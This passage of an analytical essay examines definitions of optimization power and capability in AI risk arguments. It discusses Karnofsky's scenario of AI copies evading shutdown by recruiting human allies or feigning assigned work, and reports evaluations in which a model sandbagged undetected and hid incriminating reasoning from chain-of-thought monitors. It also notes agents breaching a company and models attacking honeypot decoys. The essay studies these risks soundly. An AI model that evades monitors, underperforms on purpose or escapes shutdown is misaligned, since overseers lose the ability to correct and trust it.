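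This objection is serious if the score is meant to measure how difficult an outcome was to achieve. It is less serious for comparisons between systems with the same goal. Every outcome at least as good as the better of two outcomes is also at least as good as the worse one, so the better outcome never scores lower, whatever the baseline. Changing the baseline changes only the size of the gap. For systems with different goals, however, changing the baseline can reverse the ranking. The risk argument is about machines and people with different goals, so it can't be defended in this way.

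### Bits and stakes

The score also doesn't measure how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a switch whose setting determines whether the world survives. If both settings are equally likely, forcing the switch into the right one takes only one bit. Another reader of his post described an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere to power its search for signs that somebody tricked it.

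*How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 forum post, describes the opposite case, in which an AI might find a solution that is 10,000 bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. The post concludes that such an AI is not one to fear. A commenter replied that the small improvement is due to the problem, not to a weakness of the AI. If half of all solutions are already 99% as good as the best, another hundred bits of optimization can't improve the result much.

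We can sometimes raise the coin AI's score by choosing a more demanding baseline. If people were determined to make the coin land heads, and would succeed 1,023 times in 1,024 without the AI, preventing heads would score 10 bits. This score partly reflects the AI's ability to overcome opposition, which matters for control. It still leaves out the damage from the Dyson sphere, which is a side effect, because the measure counts only what the AI has preferences about and the AI has none about how much of the solar system it uses up.

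### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from optimization power. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" means the system can optimize in many different kinds of problem and "efficient" means it does so with few resources. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes the proposal as dividing optimization power by the resources needed, or by the optimization already put into the system. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later adopted the phrase in their definition of intelligence.

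Yudkowsky illustrates efficiency with natural selection, which produced the butterfly, something human engineers still cannot do. But it used millions of species and an immense amount of time, so he calls evolution stupid by human standards. He applies the same reasoning to a senior AI researcher's suggestion that we might measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. In his view, this treats the resources a system uses as achievements.

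Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources "really won't do". He would rather use what economists call a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to all its inputs. We could then ask how much the output rises when one input increases and the others stay the same.

A simple calculation supports him. Random guessing takes about a million tries on average to hit a 20-bit target, and about two million to hit a 21-bit target. The score per try therefore falls by almost half, even though the method is the same.

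Yudkowsky replied that production functions have their own problems. It is hard to measure the output in a hypothesis or a design for a new drug. Market prices don't solve this, because traders still need some way to value the design. An intelligent agent may also reach its goal without making the intermediate products the economist was counting. Hanson conceded that his approach leaves out some relevant details, but still thought it was much closer to reality than division.

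The risk argument can avoid most of this dispute because it depends on a system's power, not its efficiency. Another reader compared a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader with a phone that thinks like a second-grader on a thousandth of the resources. The phone is more efficient, but most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. Similarly, a machine that defeated humanity very wastefully would still have defeated it. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky writes that the idea of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Efficiency matters mainly for forecasts, since an efficient system with few resources could become powerful if given more.

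Some critics think that ignoring resources makes the measure absurd, because the best optimizer would then be exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn. *How to measure optimisation power* answers that the score depends on the outcome a system actually reaches. A machine whose exhaustive search would take a billion years will achieve nothing if somebody destroys it in a year. This answer works, but it means that the score belongs to a program together with its hardware, power supply and deadline, rather than to the program alone.

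### Plans, utilities and an impossibility result

The original formula scores an outcome that has already happened. For an action with uncertain results, mattmacdermott's review averages the scores of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, but this average can favour the worse plan.

Suppose a gambler will end up with nothing, $3 or $4, each equally likely by default. A cautious plan guarantees $3. A risky plan gives an even chance of nothing or $4, so it is worth only $2 on average. The cautious plan scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good as $3. The risky plan scores half of log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits. The risky plan scores higher because the measure uses only the order of the outcomes and ignores that $4 is only slightly better than $3.

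A utility function, which gives each outcome a number, contains the missing information. The scale of these numbers is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature. If we double them all or add 100 to each, the agent still makes the same choices. A good measure of optimization power should therefore give the same result on every such scale.

mattmacdermott considers a measure that meets this condition. We subtract the utility of the worst outcome from that of every outcome, and then ask what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. In the gambler's case, $4 contributes four sevenths of the total, so reaching it scores about 0.81 bits.

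This score depends on the worst outcome even if it could never happen, which is a problem because an impossible event shouldn't change how much optimization took place. Suppose we add a million-dollar loss with zero probability to the list. The three real outcomes are now almost equally far above the worst one, so each contributes about a third of the total, and reaching $4 scores about 1.58 bits. mattmacdermott says this effect lowers the score, but here it nearly doubles it.

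The review also examines a result by the researcher John Wentworth, who turns a utility function into a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable. An agent that maximizes expected utility then also minimizes the average number of bits needed to record what happens in a code designed for that distribution. With mattmacdermott's choice of units, each additional unit of expected utility saves exactly one bit. But doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits saved without changing the agent's preferences, so the result, though correct, doesn't provide a scale for optimization.

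Later work on the same question explains why a satisfactory measure is so hard to find. It begins with six conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding the same number to all of them makes no difference.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
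5. An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
6. If an agent chooses between two plans at random, the score is the average of the plans' scores, weighted by the chance of each.

Any measure that meets all six is provably expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and expressed on some scale. For the gambler, we could divide a plan's average gain over the default by the $4 gap between the best and worst outcomes. The cautious plan then scores about 0.17 and the risky plan about −0.08. These scores rank the plans correctly, but the expected utilities already give the same ranking.

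This is an impossibility result only if we add the informal condition that we should learn something new from the measure. Even then it is not quite conclusive, because the scale could depend on the probabilities and utilities in some informative way that nobody has thought of. But it greatly narrows the search for a measure.

One solution is to drop the condition about random choices between plans. Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of agents, suggested measuring the smallest change to the default probabilities that would let an agent do at least as well as it did. This measure meets the other five conditions. Oddly, though, with the usual formula for the distance between distributions, it gives an infinite score to an action that makes the best outcome certain, unless that outcome was certain by default.

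Another approach is to do without utilities. *Optimization*, a wiki page from Dovetail, a research group that studies agents, defines an optimizing system as one that moves up an ordering of states. Utilities then matter only for agents that have to choose between gambles. The drawback, according to *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), is that an ordering leaves very few ways to summarize a system's performance over time. We can pick out its best, worst or middle state, but we can't add states together.

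Dovetail also reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, as physicists define power as energy per unit of time. This avoids a peculiarity of Yudkowsky's usage, in which a machine can score higher by repeating a task, without becoming any more powerful. Suppose a machine solves a puzzle with eight possible positions and always reaches the best one, which scores 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle twice, there are 64 possible pairs of positions, so it scores 6 bits.

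### Solved games and easy problems

Some people feel that a measure of optimization should reflect how hard the problem is. One reader of Yudkowsky's post compared a program that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. Finding the highest peak seems to take more power, even if both end points are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty of a search depends on who is searching. What is difficult for evolution may be easy for a person, and a far more advanced mind might find chess pointless because a simple program can play it.

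He supported this with the example of checkers, for which researchers have written a program that plays provably correct moves from the start. Its moves follow from a proof, but Yudkowsky still considers it the most powerful optimizer possible for checkers from the standard starting position, though perhaps not the most efficient. He therefore rejects the conclusion that playing checkers requires no optimization, which would follow if a problem stopped requiring optimization once there was a mechanical method for solving it. I think he is right, because an opponent's chance of winning is no better when the program merely applies a known solution.

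A harder case compares two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. Far more strings qualify, so success scores lower, even though composing music is much harder than producing alternating digits, which takes only a few lines of code. A similar objection to *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtraction with a famously difficult class of logic puzzles. We can arrange the two tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at each. A pocket calculator that subtracts then gets the same score as an extraordinary machine that could solve all the puzzles.

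Yudkowsky answers that the alternating task looks easy because we see the pattern at once. Someone who could only submit strings and learn whether they had succeeded would find it harder than the music. He suggests building a separate notion of "impressiveness" on top of optimization power to account for how people search. This position is consistent, but it limits what we can do with the score. The number of bits a system achieves on one task barely predicts how it would do on another, so large scores on easy tasks are no evidence of general ability.

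### Bottle caps and livers

Other objections concern things that get good results without being optimizers. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) considers definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. By such a definition, a bottle cap optimizes for water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would probably evaporate or spill. But the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

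Filan admits that the cap fails Yudkowsky's own test, because we can describe it more simply as a rigid object of a certain shape than as something with a preference. He offers his liver as a better example. The liver is too complex to describe simply, and without it he would be dead and his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise the balance further. Yet it would be absurd to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

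The liver affects the balance through Filan's health, and evolution did optimize livers to keep bodies working. This explains why the liver is so useful, but it doesn't tell us how to exclude the liver by looking only at results. Filan concludes that a good definition will probably have to refer to how a system works inside. His reason is that training might produce a neural network that does its own optimizing for some unwelcome goal, and its developers would want to find this out from the code before they run it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had found such a definition.

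Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* also gives examples of the opposite kind. They adapt a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which a person acts freely but something else would have forced the same act if she had hesitated. A similar case would be a chess player who wins a game that an equally good substitute would have won in her absence. A definition that compares the result with what would have happened without the player doesn't count her as optimizing, though she plainly is.

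*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization by robustness instead of improbability. Under this definition, an optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way. Flint's example is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at the right answer. Similarly, builders working on a house will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight.

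The bottle cap fails this test. If a water molecule gets outside the bottle, nothing brings it back, so the system isn't moving toward a smaller set of states. With the liver, Flint instead declines to ask whether it is an optimizer. A person trying to make money and the economy around them together form an optimizing system. Flint thinks the question of which part does the optimizing may have no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

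Flint's definition also, surprisingly, counts a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system, since it will get there even if somebody nudges it. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts this and regards agents as the more interesting kind of optimizer. Flint would say that a robot that pushes the ball over obstacles makes the system more robust, so optimization is a matter of degree. It also isn't clear how much smaller the target has to be than the range of starting points.

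Flint's refusal to assign optimization to a part of a system is a difficulty for the risk argument, because the premise about control concerns machines that oppose people. If the optimizing system is a company with its staff, customers and AI software, we need some further reason to say that the software could steer without the people or against them. Flint does suggest checking whether a small change would make the system pursue a different target. No tiny change will make the valley send the ball elsewhere, but altering a few memory cells in a robot can change where it takes the ball. This property, which Flint calls retargetability, gives us some grounds for locating the goal in the robot.

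### Bostrom's other use of the term

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses "optimization power" in a different sense. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets out the formula that Bostrom gives for the growth of a system's intelligence:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the effort that goes into improving a system, whether it comes from engineers or from the system itself. He calls the system's resistance to improvement "recalcitrance". In Yudkowsky's sense, optimization power depends on the result a process achieves. A large team that spent ten years trying to improve an AI without success would have applied a great deal of optimization power in Bostrom's sense but shown almost none in Yudkowsky's.

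Replacing "intelligence" with "optimization power" makes the two senses easy to confuse, because the term then appears on both sides of the formula. A system might be very good at hitting small targets and make no effort to improve itself, so a powerful system need not become more powerful, though the reworded formula could suggest that it must by definition. Bostrom needs the separate claim, which he bases on instrumental convergence, that such a system would put some of its ability into self-improvement.

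Benthall examines what the formula implies. Let *I* stand for the system's intelligence. Suppose that the system's own contribution to the effort is proportional to its intelligence and that outsiders add a constant amount, so that the total effort is α*I* + β. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, we get

d*I*/d*t* = (α*I* + β)/*k*

and intelligence grows exponentially. For example, if outsiders contribute almost nothing and α/*k* is 0.1 per month, intelligence doubles about every seven months. This is the intelligence explosion in its simplest form.

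Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise as the system improves, because the system will probably make the easy improvements first. If recalcitrance increases linearly with intelligence, the rate of growth settles toward a constant. A system a hundred times more intelligent would then gain no more per month than it did before, and there would be no explosion. Many other relationships are possible. If recalcitrance rose with the square root of intelligence, for example, growth would continue to speed up, though more slowly than an exponential. Which case holds depends on how recalcitrance changes with intelligence, which the formula doesn't specify.

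Benthall looks at prediction because it is useful for almost any goal. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence could improve its accuracy, its speed, its starting assumptions or its data. Its calculations can at best be perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits its speed. Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to change its starting assumptions independently of data. Getting better data or hardware requires interacting with the outside world, where costs may rise. He concludes that a system is unlikely to produce an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own software, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

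The limits are real, but we can't tell from them how close to them a system would start. No system can improve on a perfect calculation, but one that starts far from perfect might still improve enormously. Benthall's argument is also strongest against a system that works entirely alone. Improvement would be costly but not impossible for a system that could buy computers, run experiments or persuade people to do so. Benthall calls his argument "not a decisive argument" against an explosion, which is more cautious than his promise in the subtitle to refute Bostrom.

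He also notes that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. This matters for claims about exponential growth, because whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. Suppose a system's intelligence doubles every seven months on one scale. On a scale that counts the doublings, as a score in bits would, the same system gains one unit every seven months, so its growth is linear. We can't tell from either description whether people could keep control. To judge that, we would need a scale that measures something that matters in a conflict, such as how much human opposition the system could overcome.

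### What the measure adds to the risk argument

Yudkowsky's measure is most useful for stating the premise that any amount of optimization power can go with almost any final goal. His formula works with any ordering of futures, including one that ranks them by the number of paperclips, so the idea of a machine that pursues paperclips with great optimization power is not contradictory. Retargetability would be better evidence that people could build such a machine, because a system whose goal we can change without damaging its skill shows that the same skill can serve different goals.

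The measure also gives some meaning to the premise that people can build systems with far more X than humans have. Ten more bits means hitting a target about a thousand times smaller. But comparing such a system with humans requires a set of outcomes and a baseline that suit both, and the result may depend heavily on which ones we choose.

It helps less with the premise about control, because a high score on one task, like Stockfish's at chess, doesn't show who would win a conflict over something else. One participant in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* suggested putting several optimizers in a room and seeing whose goal the room ends up satisfying. This would rank them directly by what matters for control. But the ranking would be a useful scale only if a much higher-ranked system nearly always won, whatever the room and the goals, which would have to be tested.

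The formula doesn't mention resources, so it doesn't support the premise that high X brings the pursuit of resources. Yudkowsky does give an example that connects the two ideas. If we found alien cables in space that carried electricity extraordinarily well, we could infer, without knowing what the electricity was for, that a powerful optimizer had made them, because we would recognize a good solution to a problem that arises for many different goals. But this inference assumes that such common problems exist, which is what the premise about resources asserts.

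Yudkowsky offers the measure as an ideal to approximate and doesn't expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems. Statisticians likewise treat perfect reasoning from evidence as an ideal, even when they can't carry it out. To apply the measure to an AI system's influence on the world, we would have to list the possible futures, estimate how likely each would be without the system, and know how the system ranks them. None of the proposals for measuring optimization power gives a figure in bits for what any actual AI system can do in the world at large.

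## Capability, competence and power over outcomes

Nobody can yet say in bits how far an AI system could steer the world, so many writers on AI risk name particular abilities instead. They ask whether a system makes good decisions, does better scientific research than people, or can break into a well-defended computer network. Researchers can test these abilities one at a time, and a critic can accept the results without taking a view on intelligence. But a list of abilities does not show what a system would try to do with them or how much it could change.

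### Competence in making decisions

In a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that the concern about AI is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not the prospect of machines becoming conscious.

Russell measures the quality of a decision by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the action. The answer depends on whose utilities we use. Suppose a hospital gives a machine the sole objective of shortening the average wait. Hiring nurses has a 90% chance of cutting the wait by 10 minutes and otherwise does nothing, so it saves 9 minutes on average. Turning away the sickest patients is certain to save 30 minutes. Turning them away is therefore the better decision by the machine's utility function. A less competent machine might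 never think of it, so in this case greater competence makes the bad result more likely.

Russell sees two problems with such competence. The machine's utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources. According to a summary of his views by the blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2022), Russell thinks the field has followed a mistaken "standard model", in which people define an objective and build a machine whose actions should achieve it. Such a machine benefits us only if we specify what we want completely and correctly. Like Kovarik and colleagues, Russell therefore puts much of the blame on what people fail to specify.

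Of the four premises in the schematic argument, Russell's wording best suits the claim that any amount of X can go with almost any final goal, since every utility function supplies its own standard for good decisions. It gives less support to the premise about control, because Russell's standard ranks the actions available to a system without requiring that there be many. A machine that can only turn one traffic light red or green might choose correctly every time and still be unable to prevail against anyone. To support the premise about control, we need evidence that a machine would have, or could get, a wide range of effective actions.

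### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says more about which abilities would matter. He focuses on systems that have all of the following:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
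- **Agentic planning.** The system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He uses "intelligence" only as a loose label for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and invites readers who dislike the word to substitute the list. He says he does not mean "optimization power". Natural selection can hit very small targets without planning, so it has optimization power on Yudkowsky's measure but isn't an agentic planner.

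AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as an agentic planner because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. It has no strategic awareness, since its model covers only the board. Thermostats and bottle caps do not plan at all. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a language model an agentic planner, because it would have to choose its outputs to promote some objective. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if people tried to switch it off, and would use that knowledge to plan.

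Advanced capability supports the premise about control, because it makes a system's attempts to gain power worth taking seriously. Agentic planning and strategic awareness support the premise that high X leads a system to pursue resources and control. A system can hardly seek power as a means to an end if it doesn't plan, or if its models don't represent what power would let it do. But a system with all three abilities might still have no objective that power would serve, so *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists power-seeking as a separate claim in its account of Carlsmith's argument.

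Carlsmith defines advanced capability by tasks that bring power, but he avoids assuming what he needs to prove by setting a low threshold. He wants a condition that a dangerous system would have to meet, accepts that many harmless systems may meet it too, and doubts that any threshold picks out exactly the dangerous ones. He also points out that how much power a task brings depends on society and technology. If every bank and power station installed software that nobody could break into, for example, a system's skill at hacking would bring it much less power, though the system hadn't changed.

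The rest of Carlsmith's argument consists of claims about engineers and institutions. In outline, he argues that by 2070:

1. APS systems will become technically possible and affordable.
2. People will have strong reasons to build and deploy them.
3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much more difficult to make than ones that would, but that people still find attractive to deploy.
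4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, which he puts at over a trillion dollars in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's claim about difficulty concerns the systems people would try to build, so he doesn't have to defend a thesis about all possible combinations of ability and goals. This makes his argument more relevant to real decisions than the orthogonality thesis alone, but new evidence about how training works could also weaken it more easily.

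He first put the probability that all six claims are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. In the original estimate he gave the first claim about 65%, which implies a probability of about 8% that the other five are all true if the first is. So most of his doubt was about what people and machines would do, rather than whether people could build such machines.

Carlsmith gives reasons why people might automate advanced tasks with systems that lack agentic planning or strategic awareness. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require either, specialized systems may need them less, and developers might avoid them because of the danger. He also noted in 2021 that existing systems seemed to lack at least one of the two. That evidence is weaker now that developers sell agents that use tools and work on long tasks. The distinction between capability and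 these two properties still matters, because a system could outperform every human chemist without modeling how staying switched on would help it achieve its objectives.

### Defeating humanity without superintelligence

Most versions of the risk argument assume machines far more capable than people. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* drops this assumption. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people consistently build AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why the systems would do this and asks only whether they would succeed.

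Karnofsky thinks Bostrom's picture of a superintelligence with extraordinary powers of invention and persuasion already gives many people reason to believe AI could defeat humanity. But he argues that systems no more capable than skilled humans could also win, because there could be so many of them. His example uses a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power future AI might need. It involves a system, first built around 2036, that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.

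Suppose that training this system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

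This estimate doesn't need to be exact. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would still be about 30 million copies. If each took a thousand times as much, there would be about 300,000, roughly the workforce of one or two large technology companies, and the comparison with the human population would be less striking.

In the schematic argument, this changes what it means to have far more X than humans have. No individual copy needs to be better than a capable person, so the objection that superintelligence is impossible or ill-defined doesn't apply. People would still have to build a system that could do nearly all remote human work, cheaply enough to run in huge numbers. A population of such copies might not count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's 2003 definition, which also excludes the scientific community.

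Karnofsky argues that AI systems could avoid being shut down by recruiting human allies to rent property and computers for them, or by making it look as if they were still doing their assigned work. He expects people to give AIs much of their power anyway, because it would be profitable to run huge numbers of them and put them in charge of robots, companies and perhaps weapons. Even if people were more careful and ran only a few, one AI might break into enough servers to make some copies of itself, then earn money and buy more computing power through human allies.

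Another objection is that rival companies and governments would have their own AI systems, so no single system could dominate. Karnofsky answers that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This holds only if the AIs act together, which he has told readers to assume. That is a large assumption, because in his most threatening scenarios the AIs acting together include even those that people are using to defend themselves. Copies of one system might cooperate easily, but systems trained by different companies for different purposes might have less reason to.

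Karnofsky concludes that anyone who accepts his argument should be worried even before asking how AI systems might come to have goals of their own. Few things could end civilization "if they 'tried'", and he thinks people who want to build one should have to explain why it would be safe. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't establish how likely such an attack is, since that depends on the questions about goals and cooperation he sets aside.

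### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI developers now use capability in their safety policies. A policy of this kind identifies a dangerous task, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and requires stronger safeguards if a model can do it. The developer can apply the policy without deciding whether the model is intelligent or has goals.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's policy, the Preparedness Framework. The model could, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

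In August 2026, OpenAI first wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold for such capabilities, the first of its models to do so. The evidence came partly from a benchmark on which Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have encountered the problems in training, so it also built a test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and experts examined how the model did against a hardened web browser and operating system.

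Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, with more limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

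Under OpenAI's definition, Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". The definition doesn't imply that Astra has such access or would use it, and it doesn't compare Astra's general ability with that of humans. Meeting the threshold is therefore evidence, from one important domain, for the premise that people can build highly capable systems. It supports the premise about control only to the extent that this domain would be decisive in a conflict.

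The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber capability more directly by having models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of the model did so in 6 of 10.

One complete success shows that a model can carry out the whole attack under the conditions of the test. The improvement between the two versions is less certain. If they were equally capable, chance alone would give the newer version at least six of the nine successes in twenty attempts about 18% of the time. Small gains in reliability can also greatly raise the success rate on a long task that requires every step, so a modest change in ability can look sudden. If the steps were independent and a model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at about 96.3% of them to complete the attack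 in 30% of attempts, and at about 98.4% to complete it in 60%. This calculation is a simplification, because in a real attempt a model may recover from a mistake.

AI systems can cause harm before anyone settles whether they are intelligent. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach as a sign of growing risk.

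Knowing how capable a system is also gives us little basis for predicting what it will tend to do. OpenAI gave models very difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment that contained honeypots, decoy targets they could attack instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra, a later and more capable model, never did. Someone who expected the model with greater cyber capability to be more likely to exceed its instructions would have been wrong.

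OpenAI made both models, and its comparison covers only the situations it tested. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand tasks has about a 90% chance of getting through a hundred without an incident. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives further evidence for the same conclusion. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

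The same document reports, less reassuringly, that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while working, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI monitors this reasoning for signs of misconduct. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. A system that did this without instructions could appear to fall short of a threshold it had crossed, so a low score isn't always evidence of low capability. OpenAI's tests don't show that Astra underperforms deliberately without instructions.

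The framework has to address both what a model can do and what it tends to do. A malicious user could use Astra's cyber skills to attack a target, and the model might take harmful actions that nobody authorized. OpenAI needs safeguards against both risks, and a single capability threshold can trigger them because both involve the same skill. Whether agents in general will tend to seek power is a separate question that depends on how their goals work.

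### From capability to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want to stop talking about intelligence, but they reach a much less alarming conclusion. In a passage of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts and divide intelligence into capability and power (the ability to modify one's environment). They argue that power is what matters for AI's effects on the world, and that making a system more capable doesn't automatically give it more power.

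According to dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who expect superintelligence tend to assume that more capable systems will inevitably be more powerful, and therefore ask how to avoid losing control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor instead think institutions, incentives and regulation can determine how much power a capable system gets.

Narayanan and Kapoor develop this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. After developers build a model, someone has to turn it into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organizations or laws may have to change before it has much effect. Any of these steps can take a long time. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of not modernizing it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect gradual effects even if AI capabilities keep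 improving rapidly.

This also explains why they aren't very interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design. Many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, and a better design would not remove them. Benthall made a similar point about data and hardware. Kapoor argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices for any real power.

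Human history offers some support for separating ability from power. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that humans, not chimpanzees, control the fate of the planet, and many people attribute this to intelligence. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or help might also do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, since human power depends heavily on inherited culture and technology.

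But AI systems can use human technology too, and form groups of their own. A new system could benefit from thousands of years of cultural development without having to repeat it. So although the history shows that ability alone isn't enough for power, capable machines might still acquire power quickly.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people have strong reasons to remove the obstacles to adoption. dkalish thinks that the pursuit of profit and the competition between the United States and China will speed up adoption. Other critics say that the essay pays too much attention to cautious organizations. They mention a social media site that briefly withdrew its chatbot after a series of abusive posts, then restored it, and huge numbers of people kept asking it factual questions. A hospital may take years to trust a new system while other users adopt it immediately, and a dangerous system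 would need only some of those early users.

*AI is not normal technology*, a forum post, accepts that benchmarks can overstate usefulness, that capable systems may be unreliable, and that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow. It objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could largely accept this as a claim about the long run, since they compare AI to electricity and don't claim that progress will stop. They disagree with the risk argument about whether people will keep control while the changes happen.

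Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, objects that there is no reason evolution on the African savanna would have made humans as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he has misunderstood the comparison. They mean trained teams with good tools, possibly including AI, rather than the unaided human brain.

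That reply is fair, but it makes human strength depend partly on AI. If a team can match an advanced AI at forecasting only by using another AI, its performance won't protect it when the AI it uses is unreliable or works against it. Karnofsky's assumption that all the systems would cooperate is extreme, but even one compromised assistant could be a serious problem for the people who rely on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles apply most clearly to power that people give a machine, rather than power that it takes for itself. A bank can decide not to let an AI system approve loans, however good the system's predictions are. But a system that can break into computers may be able to get access that nobody decided to give it. Unlike the ability to translate or diagnose disease, this ability can itself overcome one of the external limits on the system's power.

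OpenAI could limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber skills and stop suspicious actions, so the same capability brought different amounts of power under different arrangements. Yet OpenAI considers unauthorized action a danger during internal development as well as after release. This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They could answer that giving a model tools inside a company is already deployment. If so, slow adoption provides less of the protection they expect, because a developer can give its own model tools long before hospitals or government agencies decide whether to use it.

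Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument rests partly on slow adoption, but they also claim that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this doesn't look especially difficult. The claim about control matters more for the risk argument, because effective control would prevent a disaster that slow adoption might only delay. Carlsmith agrees that systems that don't seek power would be easier to contain, because they wouldn't resist correction. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how hard it would be to control power-seeking systems.

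### A laboratory test of AI assistance

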